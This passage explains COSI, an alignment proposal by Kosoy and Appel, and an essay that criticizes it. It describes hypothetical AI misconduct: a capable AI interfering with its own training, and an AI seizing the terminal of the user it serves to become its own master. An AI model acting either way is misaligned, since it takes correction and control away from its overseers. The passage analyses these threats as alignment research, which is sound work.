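The 2026 essay *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that all approaches to alignment face the same obstacle. The relation an AI should have to a person is too complex to write down in advance, so the AI has to learn it by interacting with people. But an AI competent enough to learn it may also be competent enough to interfere with its own training.

The essay describes COSI as an attempt to avoid this by writing the relation down, and criticizes it for relying on assumptions "which very few people understand well enough to question". The essay also expresses hope that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence.

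One of the essay's general objections is that an AI told to serve whoever controls a certain terminal might seize the terminal and become its own master. COSI addresses this by identifying the user from the AI's earliest interactions and using only the values the user had before the AI could influence them, since a later seizure can't change either. The essay's other question, what counts as an agent when people match no simple mathematical object perfectly, is harder to answer with COSI.

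Kosoy had given a partial answer in 2023. She argued that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already presupposes that people have values, so the right model for the question is one in which those values are roughly well defined. She compared this to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison justifies using an approximation, but astronomers can check that theirs is good enough. Nobody has yet shown that small errors in modelling a person remain small when a far more capable AI acts on the model.

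Kosoy replied to the essay's warning on behalf of herself and CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, while noting that Appel might have his own view. She hopes they will build a superintelligence based on COSI or a later version of it, but only when four conditions hold.

- The theory is much more developed.
- They have tested the assumptions thoroughly in theory. This means reducing them to a simple, intuitive core, working out what they imply, and connecting them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
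- They have tested the assumptions in practice, by building scaled-down models and examining them with interpretability tools derived from the theory.
- They can't wait for stronger evidence, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

She added that CORAL welcomes careful criticism and would support a global moratorium that also applied to CORAL. Without one, CORAL doesn't promise to wait for an academic consensus that she thinks will never come.

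The first three conditions are far from met. Kosoy's plan starts with an informal model, moves to a rigorous toy model and then to a realistic one, and in 2023 she placed the protocol at the informal stage. There are also few people to do the work. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding appeal, described a team of two, Kosoy and Appel, and sought money for a third researcher, but it raised nothing.

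The fourth condition could be met long before the others. As worded, Kosoy's reply would still not permit CORAL to build, because all four must hold. But CORAL would be judging its own readiness when it had the most reason to hurry, and the reply gives no outside reviewer the power to stop it.
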